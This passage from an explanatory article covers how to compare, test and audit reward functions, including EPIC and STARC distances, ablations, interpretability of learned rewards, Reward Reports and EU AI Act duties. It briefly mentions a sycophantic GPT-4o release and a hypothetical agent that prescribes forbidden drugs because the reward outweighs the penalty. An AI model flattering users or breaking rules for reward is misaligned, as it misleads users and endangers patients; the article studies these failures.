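| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Depot to client | 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Client to depot | 0 | −1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Stay at client | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.375 |

The plain and shaped rewards look different but become identical. The second step puts the results on a common scale, and the third compares them. EPIC does both with the correlation ρ, which ignores scale:

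distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It is 0 between the plain and shaped rewards. The plain and return-trip rewards have a correlation of 0.6 and a distance of 0.45. Without the first step, their correlation would be −0.33, as if the two aims conflicted, even though the van has to come back before it can deliver again. Their distance is above 0 because the two rewards can lead to different policies. If the road back closed, for example, only the plain reward would make the outward trip worthwhile.

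EPIC's main advantage over watching a trained agent is that it can detect differences between reward functions that would affect behavior only in other environments. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions for a grid with a cliff that lead to the same route when every step goes as planned. If the ground is slippery, one leads to a detour away from the edge and the other doesn't. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, even when the tester computes it for the grid without slipping.

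#### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that the best policy under one reward function loses at most

16 × K × (size of the rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

when the other reward function judges it. The size of the rewards is their root mean square. K measures how well the moves used to calculate the distance cover the moves that the best policies make, and it is at least 1. As the distance approaches 0, so does the loss.

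The limit is often too loose to be useful. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, returns can range from −100 to 100, so no policy can do more than 200 worse than the best one. The formula gives a limit below 200 only if the distance is under 0.125/K. In a world with 100 states and four actions, giving equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. If K were that high, the distance would have to be below about three millionths.

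Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions for a maze by several methods. Two were within 0.07 of the true reward, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two others were more than 0.5 away, and agents trained on them did badly. The same was true in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

They also built a reward function to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, the "mirage", where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on a random agent's moves and 0.00005 on an expert's, but agents trained on it did as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only a mixture of random and expert moves revealed the problem, giving a distance of 0.40, because it included paths where the agent went round the wall and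 then strayed from the goal.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC covers such a broad range of moves that it evaluates learned rewards on some unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper's own distance, DARD, uses the environment's rules to avoid impossible moves.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. They follow the same three steps, but the first step also ignores differences that average out over chance. If an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, paying 10 for a win and nothing for a loss is the same as paying 5 either way. One way to carry out this step is to pick any policy π and replace each reward with

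E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the average return from state s under π, and the average E is now over the states to which the action can lead.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that the worst possible loss, as a share of the range of achievable returns, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some policy change that raises the return under one reward function substantially lowers it under the other. EPIC has no such guarantee relative to the range of returns. However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment, so the tester must recalculate it if the environment changes.

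In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions, on a scale where opposite ones are 2 apart. They attribute this to noise, which can only add to the estimate. The estimates still ranked the other rewards correctly: 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite.

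A distance in the middle of the scale may mean that two reward functions are largely unrelated, not that one is half right. On EPIC's scale, two uncorrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1 and reports that almost all reward functions are close to 0.5 apart.

These distances need a trusted reward function and cannot detect any bias it contains. They also assume that both reward functions share a discount factor and that only expected returns matter. For a patient who will have a treatment once, a certain return of 5 may be far better than an even chance of 10 or nothing, but the two are equal under a STARC distance because their expected returns are the same.

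When no trusted reward function exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward functions learned by different methods. If many are close together, they are more likely to be right. This test fails if the methods share a mistake, as methods that learn from the same raters probably do.

### Changing or removing one term at a time

A designer without a trusted reward function can still find out which reward terms matter by running a weight sweep, which means changing one weight gradually and noting where the best policy changes. In the speed bump example, with the weight on cost saving fixed at 0.5, the best policy changes when the weight on speed reaches about 0.22. The passenger's weight on speed was 0.1 and could more than double before the car's behaviour changed, so a small error in eliciting it would do no harm, whereas almost any error could do harm if the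 weight were 0.21.

In an ablation, the designer removes a term completely. The table does this for the speed bump with the passenger's original weights.

| Term removed | Brake | Accelerate | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | Brake |
| Speed | 1.04 | −0.50 | Brake |
| Cost saving | 0.80 | 0.10 | Brake |
| Comfort | 0.16 | 0.40 | Accelerate |

Only removing the comfort term changes the decision, although cost saving has the largest weight. An ablation can also reveal a term that has almost no effect. Removing the collision term from the CARLA reward raises the score of a crash by only 0.00002, so an ablation would have shown anyone relying on that term for safety that it barely penalizes crashes.

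Removing terms one at a time can miss an overlap between them. Suppose a manoeuvre earns 30 points but causes a collision, which loses 50 points under a collision penalty and another 50 under a repair-cost term. Removing either term still leaves a net loss of 20, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both leaves a gain of 30.

Two of the reward functions in Muslimani and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty data differ in only one of their four numbers, apparently the one for being hungry but not thirsty, which is 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Agents trained on the first averaged 31.6 steps without hunger, and agents trained on the second averaged 1.2. But results for the first varied widely, with a standard deviation of 43, because many agents failed to learn the task at all, so a designer who trained one agent on each could easily have seen no difference.

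Retraining for every setting takes a lot of compute and adds this kind of noise. With a weighted sum, the designer can instead store each policy's return on every objective and recalculate the scores under new weights. This takes almost no time, but it compares only policies that have already been trained. The delivery company could sweep the weights on its two clients from 0 to 1 without the balanced policy ever scoring highest, because the fault is in the form of the utility function.

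Both tests can show, without a reference standard, that a term matters, but the designer still needs one to decide which behaviour is right. The tests also cannot reveal an objective that the designer never included, because there is no term to change or remove.

### Looking inside a learned reward function

When the reward function is a neural network, it has no separate terms to remove. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapted existing methods for interpreting policies to this case. A saliency map shows how strongly the predicted reward responds to a small change in each part of the input, such as a pixel. An occlusion map shows how much the prediction changes when each region of an image is blurred in turn. Both maps suggest what the network relies on, and the tester can then check this with counterfactual inputs, which are artificial situations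 built for the purpose.

Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward of an agent in a small grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which appeared in one of two corners. The network's inputs were images of the grid before and after each move. A saliency map showed that the network's predictions depended little on the first image. This was suspicious because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so only the first image shows where the goal was.

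The researchers guessed that the network only checked whether a goal was visible in the second image. When they deleted the goal, the network predicted a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and the agent reached the first, it predicted about 0. With many goals on the grid, it predicted a large negative number. The network's predictions were accurate in ordinary episodes, so testing it on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

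A wrong learned reward doesn't always lead to a bad policy. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on the learned reward in a grid with two goals, and these agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The reward predictions were wrong, but they were still slightly higher when the agent covered a goal. The learned reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

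The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network predicted rewards largely from changes in the score display. Without the display, its predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the corresponding scores were 712 and 1,746. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead.

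Saliency maps raise false alarms because they treat every change in the reward function's output as important. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes the output greatly but leaves the best policy the same, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can change the policy completely. Michaud and colleagues suggest building on distance measures such as EPIC, which ignore differences that don't affect policies.

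With these methods, testers judge a reward model against their own knowledge of which features should matter. They would notice if a car's reward model responded to the brake light on the dashboard instead of the road ahead. But the map would still look sensible if the model responded to the right features in the wrong proportions, such as by giving a cyclist's safety a tenth of the weight it deserves.

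Counterfactual inputs are more conclusive, but someone has to think of them. For language models, testers can partly automate this step by scoring every token in the vocabulary, as Christian and colleagues did. Testers can't score every possible whole answer, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion answers of just two tokens.

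## What would an audit of the specification involve?

An audit has to test how a reward function ranks policies and also cover questions that such a test cannot answer, namely who chose the function, why they chose it, and whether it still suits the setting where the agent works. Three published proposals address parts of this task. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a document that designers write about a system and keep updating after deployment. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) proposes an "evidence card", a structured record of what a medical study has established and what remains unknown. Vamplew and colleagues, in their reply to "Reward is Enough", outline a cycle of reviewing an agent's trade-offs and adjusting them.

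These three proposals and the tests already described suggest a sequence of seven steps. None of the proposals sets out the whole sequence, so the order is inferred from how the steps depend on one another.

| Step | What the auditor does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and standard | Establishes what the agent controls and writes down the reference standard | Scope: *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. Writing the standard down first: inferred |
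| 2. Recover the specification | Collects every reward term, weight, unit and time setting, with the reason for each | Gilbert and colleagues; Zhao |
| 3. Identify who is affected | Lists the people whose interests the rewards include and those they leave out | Gilbert and colleagues; Zhao |
| 4. Test | Checks the reward function on paper, then on recorded episodes and trained agents | Tests: published. Their order: inferred |
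| 5. Compare alternatives | Finds the best policy under other weights, horizons and forms of utility function | Weights and horizons: Zhao. Forms: inferred |
| 6. Report | Separates errors from choices that someone accountable has to make | Inferred |
| 7. Repeat | Sets the dates and events that reopen the audit | All three proposals |

### Before testing

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, companies usually restrict reinforcement learning to a narrow part of a decision and keep the controller or ranking system around it. In Meta's advertising auctions, for example, the learner only tunes the parameters of an existing bidding controller. An auditor who examined only the learner's reward would miss whatever that controller optimises. The survey therefore recommends that evidence of a deployment cover what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which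 guardrails and fallbacks the company used, and how the company measured the effects.

In a hospital, the scope of the audit includes the staff. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so patients are treated under a joint policy of clinicians and machine. An auditor who tests only the machine's policy is therefore not testing the policy that patients are treated under.

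The auditor should write down the reference standard before seeing any results. Otherwise the operator can choose a standard that the system already meets. The delivery company, for example, could judge policy A by total deliveries, on which A does well, and never mention the client who gets only one delivery.

On Zhao's evidence card, researchers would document the specification by listing every reward component with its scale and timing, every constraint, and the stakeholders who helped select them. If the reward uses a substitute for the outcome that matters, they would also give the evidence linking the two. A reward for short hospital stays, for instance, can encourage premature discharge.

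The auditor also needs to know whether the specification prevents the agent from breaking a rule or only penalizes it for doing so. Zhao argues that designers should not express strict clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the agent can accept the penalty in exchange for a larger reward. An agent that loses 1,000 points for prescribing a forbidden combination of drugs will still prescribe it if it expects doing so to earn 1,001 points elsewhere.

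The reasons for a reward's weights are harder to recover than the weights themselves. A weight of 0.1 may be a measured preference, the result of a change of units, or the value that happened to make training work. Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' survey had used trial and error, so in many projects nobody will have decided on the trade-off that the weight represents. Zhao also wants researchers to record the policies they rejected during development. If a language model helped write the reward, an auditor should be able to trace each term to a stakeholder's request.

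### Reward Reports

The template that Gilbert and colleagues propose has six sections:

- *System details* names the organisation responsible and the period in which it uses the reward function.
- *Optimisation intent* covers the goal, the metrics in the reward, the metrics that the operator only monitors, and known failures.
- *Institutional interface* covers the people affected and how they can contest a decision.
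- *Implementation* covers how the designers built and scaled the reward, how they measure each part of it, and which algorithm and data they use.
- *Evaluation* covers tests before and after deployment and the standards the system has to meet.
- *System maintenance* sets dates for review, lists events that trigger an earlier one, and ends with a changelog.

Separating the metrics in the reward from those the operator only monitors is especially useful. Training pushes up whatever is in the reward, so a metric outside it is a more independent measure of the result. OpenAI had no such measure of sycophancy when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o.

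Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their template and earlier ones, such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one moment. They also ask how the system would behave under other specifications, but designers need to answer only "if applicable". A designer could fill in the whole template without learning that a different utility function would have led to a better policy.

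One worked example is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The report is based on public documents and help from Meta's team. It lists users' votes and several safety classifiers as performance metrics, but its entry on the reward mentions only minimising safety risk. The report gives no weights, so a reader can't work out how much engagement Meta would give up for safety. The entry on how Meta measures the reward is blank, and Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model.

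In the report, users of the largest version of the chatbot gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of its messages and marked about 1% as off topic. If people vote only on exceptional messages, the chatbot may be far less helpful than its ratings suggest, and a model trained on those votes would learn little about ordinary conversation.

The example on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, includes a complete formula. The site ranks films by

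0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity,

where each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. The popularity weight looks small. But it can lift the most popular film above another whose rating rank is up to 0.11 higher, since 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. With about 30,000 films and evenly spaced ranks, that is some 3,300 places. The designers' stated reason is evidence that the blend improves user satisfaction. An auditor would want to see the results for other weights too.

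Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports on MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and on an imaginary traffic system. They opened their collection to contributions. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues invited practitioners to write more reports at a workshop in June 2022, in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022). It is unclear whether any company has since kept such a report on its own system. The published examples suggest that outsiders can fill in much of the template, but they can't show whether doing so leads a company to change its reward.

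### A short audit of the delivery service

Suppose an auditor examines the delivery company with two large clients, North and South. The agent decides which client each van serves, but not how many vans the company owns. Before running any tests, the auditor asks the operations director what counts as neglecting a client. The director says fewer than four deliveries on any day, and the auditor uses that as the reference standard.

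The specification gives the agent one point per delivery, with one-day episodes and no discounting. The utility function is a weighted sum with 0.52 on North and 0.48 on South. The engineers took these weights from each client's share of last year's revenue. South had no say in them, and nobody recorded a reason for using a sum. The people affected include both clients, the drivers and everyone waiting for a parcel.

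The company's logs show ten deliveries a day to North and one to South, which is policy A. Under the company's weights, policy A scores 5.68, while policy C, with one delivery to North and ten to South, scores 5.32. The agent is therefore doing what the specification rewards, so failed training isn't the cause. The auditor also confirms that both warehouses count deliveries the same way.

Next, the auditor varies the weight on North from 0 to 1, using the company's stored returns for each trained policy. C scores highest at every weight below one half, A scores highest at every weight above it, and they tie at one half. If North's share of revenue fell from 52% to 49%, South's deliveries would rise from one a day to ten.

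Zhao argues that when small changes in the reward produce qualitatively different policies, a study has found a problem with the specification instead of a winning policy. That is a good rule here, but almost any sweep of the weight will reach a point where the best policy changes. The change is worrying when it lies close to the chosen weight and the policies on either side treat people very differently, and both are true of this company.

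Every agent the company trained used a weighted sum, so the stored returns cover only A and C. The auditor therefore trains new agents under different forms of utility function and finds policy B, with five deliveries to each client. (A dispatcher with a map might have found it sooner.)

| Utility function | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.52 on North | 5.68 | 5.00 | 5.32 | A |
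| Weighted sum, 0.49 on North | 5.41 | 5.00 | 5.59 | C |
| Smaller of the two totals | 1 | 5 | 1 | B |
| Number of clients with at least four deliveries | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Total deliveries, minus 0.5 for each one below four | 9.5 | 10 | 9.5 | B |

The last row shows the tradeoff between total deliveries and balance. A and C each make 11 deliveries but leave one client three deliveries short of the minimum. If the company deducts k points for each missing delivery, A and C score 11 − 3k and B scores 10, so even a small penalty, anything above one third of a point, makes B the best choice.

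The auditor's finding could read as follows:

The specification is biased against South by the company's own standard of at least four deliveries a day to each client, because South receives one. No choice of weights corrects this. The fleet can make five deliveries a day to each client, which is one fewer delivery a day in total. The company can obtain this policy by changing the form of the utility function, for example by deducting half a point for each delivery below the minimum.

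This part of the report concerns an error, because the vans do something the director said the company should not do. The auditor can't determine whether a minimum of four is right, now that the director knows what the company must give up to meet it. The director may decide that one delivery a day to South is acceptable after all. South may say that it needs six, which only policy C provides, and C leaves North with one. The auditor can calculate what the company would give up under each standard, but the company has to choose one and defend its choice to both clients.

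The engineers shouldn't settle this alone because, as Vamplew and colleagues explain, they are rarely experts in ethics or law, don't own the benefits of the system, and may not be responsible for deploying it. The manager of North's account, whose bonus depends on North's deliveries, shouldn't settle it alone either.

### Repeating the audit after deployment

The finding can go out of date even if nobody changes the code. Suppose the company keeps policy A, and South responds by giving some of its business to a rival. North's share of revenue rises from 52% to 60%, and next year the engineers raise North's weight to match. The neglect of South now looks better justified, although it caused the change in revenue share. Zhao warns of the same loop in healthcare, where giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit it appears to get from them, which can then seem to justify giving it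 even fewer.

In the review-and-adjust cycle of Vamplew and colleagues, the agent first learns a set of policies that covers all possible utility functions. The agent or its overseers then select one policy, the agent carries it out, and an overseer reviews the outcome. An incident can trigger the review, but so can a regular inspection. The repair depends on what went wrong:

- If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer selects another policy from the set, which needs no new training. When South complains, the company switches from A to B.
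- If the predicted results were wrong, the agent needs more training. Roadworks might cut B from five deliveries each to three.
- If an objective was missing, the designers have to change the model itself. Residents near the depot might object to vans leaving at night, which no reward covers.

The first repair works only if the set contains the policy that people want. A set built for weighted sums would not include B.

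Vamplew and colleagues also want an agent to hand a decision back to people when it is too uncertain which trade-off they would want. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. The system should ask a responsible person what to do, and shut down safely if no one answers. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review. An auditor could use such reports to find situations the designers didn't foresee.

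How quickly a review leads to a repair depends on who is watching which numbers, as the traffic example by Gilbert and colleagues illustrates. An agent advises self-driving cars near a freeway exit in California, and its reward at each step is

25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (sum over these cars of any shortfall below a one-second gap),

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and each gap is the time to the car in front. The state transport department meets two cities every six weeks to review the system. On 1 April, the department reports that the agent is slowing diesel vehicles near the exit. The officials start to monitor diesel traffic but leave the reward alone, since accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased. In May, they note that fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit. Only on 12 June, ten weeks after the first report, do they hold an emergency meeting, because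 residents of a neighbouring city are complaining about diesel vehicles on their streets.

The officials in this story find the cause by reading earlier entries in the changelog, which is what Gilbert and colleagues designed it for. But the story is invented, so it isn't evidence that a real changelog would help as much. The story also illustrates a weakness in using the average state of traffic before the agent arrived as the system's standard, because traffic can improve on average while diesel drivers and people on nearby streets are worse off.

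An auditor could have raised other questions from the report's numbers alone. If one self-driving car cuts its gap from one second to half a second, the penalty is 0.05, the same as for a fall of 0.05 metres per second in the speed of the traffic. The report states that stakeholders agreed on the reward's parameters, but an official could easily agree to "safe following distances" without realising how little they affect the reward. The report also counts 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds in an hour, when there are 18,000. If an engineer trusted that count and assumed that each step lasts two seconds, the discount factor of 0.999 would halve the value of a reward after 23 minutes instead of 2.3.

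### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already requires some of these steps. Its *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. It must also explain the reasons and assumptions behind key design choices, including assumptions about the people the system is meant to be used on. The documentation must also cover whether the performance metrics are appropriate, which unintended outcomes are foreseeable, how the system has changed over time and how the provider monitors it after sale.

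This list corresponds closely to the second, third and seventh steps of the audit. It matches the fifth less well, because the only trade-offs the annex mentions are those in the technical solutions a provider adopts to comply with the Act's requirements. On a plain reading, a provider could write "a weighted sum of deliveries, with weights based on revenue", explain why, and satisfy this item without finding out that policy B exists. The annex does not require the provider to compare policies under other utility functions or to publish the documentation.

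Most providers also have more time than the Act originally gave them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and providers of systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. A system that only plans van routes may fall outside these fields, but one that also assigns work to drivers might fall under employment.

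National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), enforcement cannot begin in practice until member states have set up those authorities.

A similar duty already exists for large language models. The Act's text, in *AI Act Documents* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes nearly the same wording about what a general-purpose model is designed to optimise for, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the obligations for providers of such models have begun to apply. A developer that combines several reward signals, as OpenAI does, would have to describe them in some form. The qualifier "as applicable" makes it debatable whether the description must include the weight given to each signal.

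### Access, independence and cost

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets the auditor see and do. The auditor in the delivery example would have reached different conclusions at each level of access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Delivery logs | South gets one delivery a day. The cause could be the weights, the form of the utility function, failed training or too few vans |
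| Logs, utility function and stored returns | The agent does what the specification rewards, and no other weight gives both clients four deliveries |
| All of these, and permission to train new agents | A balanced policy exists and costs one delivery a day |

An auditor who has only the logs can report the harm but not what to change. If the auditor has the stored returns but can't run new training, they might wrongly tell South that nothing better is possible. Even published work can omit details an audit needs. Knox and colleagues, for example, had to write to researchers who had published driving rewards to get missing details.

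A company may object that its reward function is a trade secret. This is a stronger reason to keep the weights confidential than to refuse an audit. The delivery auditor needed the utility function, each policy's returns and a way to train new agents, but not the customer lists or the routing code. The published finding doesn't include the weights, so readers can't repeat the calculation and have to trust the auditor. Publishing the three pairs of delivery totals would let anyone check that no weighted sum selects B, and would reveal little that the clients can't count for themselves.

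That trust depends on the auditor's independence. A Reward Report is mostly a self-description, and its writers choose which failures to list. Vamplew and colleagues allow the overseer in their cycle to be a person, the AI system itself or another AI system. A system that reviews its own decisions may catch prediction errors, but it would judge its trade-offs by the same utility function that produced them. An outside auditor whom the company selects and pays has a milder version of this problem, since the auditor may lose the next contract after a harsh report.

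*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* recommends making Reward Reports part of external oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties can audit design choices and people can contest them in court. The template that Gilbert and colleagues later published also includes a named group of stakeholders who can demand an audit. If South could do so, it wouldn't have to wait for the company to notice a problem. It would still need a say in the reference standard, because an independent auditor who measures only total deliveries will find nothing wrong.

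Checks on paper and weight sweeps take few resources, but training new agents takes many more. Comparing four specifications with five runs each, to average out random variation, requires twenty training runs. That is easy for a small fleet of vans but could be infeasible for a large language model, where an auditor might have to use smaller models or test only the reward model. Repeating the audit also takes staff time. In the traffic example, three public bodies meet about eight times a year and the operator retrains the agent after each meeting, so an audit of one version soon describes an agent that is no longer in use.

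Zhao suggests setting priorities by requiring more evidence when an agent's actions take effect immediately and are hard to reverse. A film site that shows a poor list can show a better one tomorrow, so a yearly check on paper may be enough. A dose of a vasopressor can't be taken back once given, so an agent that chooses the dose without a doctor's approval would justify the full sequence, including new training runs and clinicians from outside the hospital.
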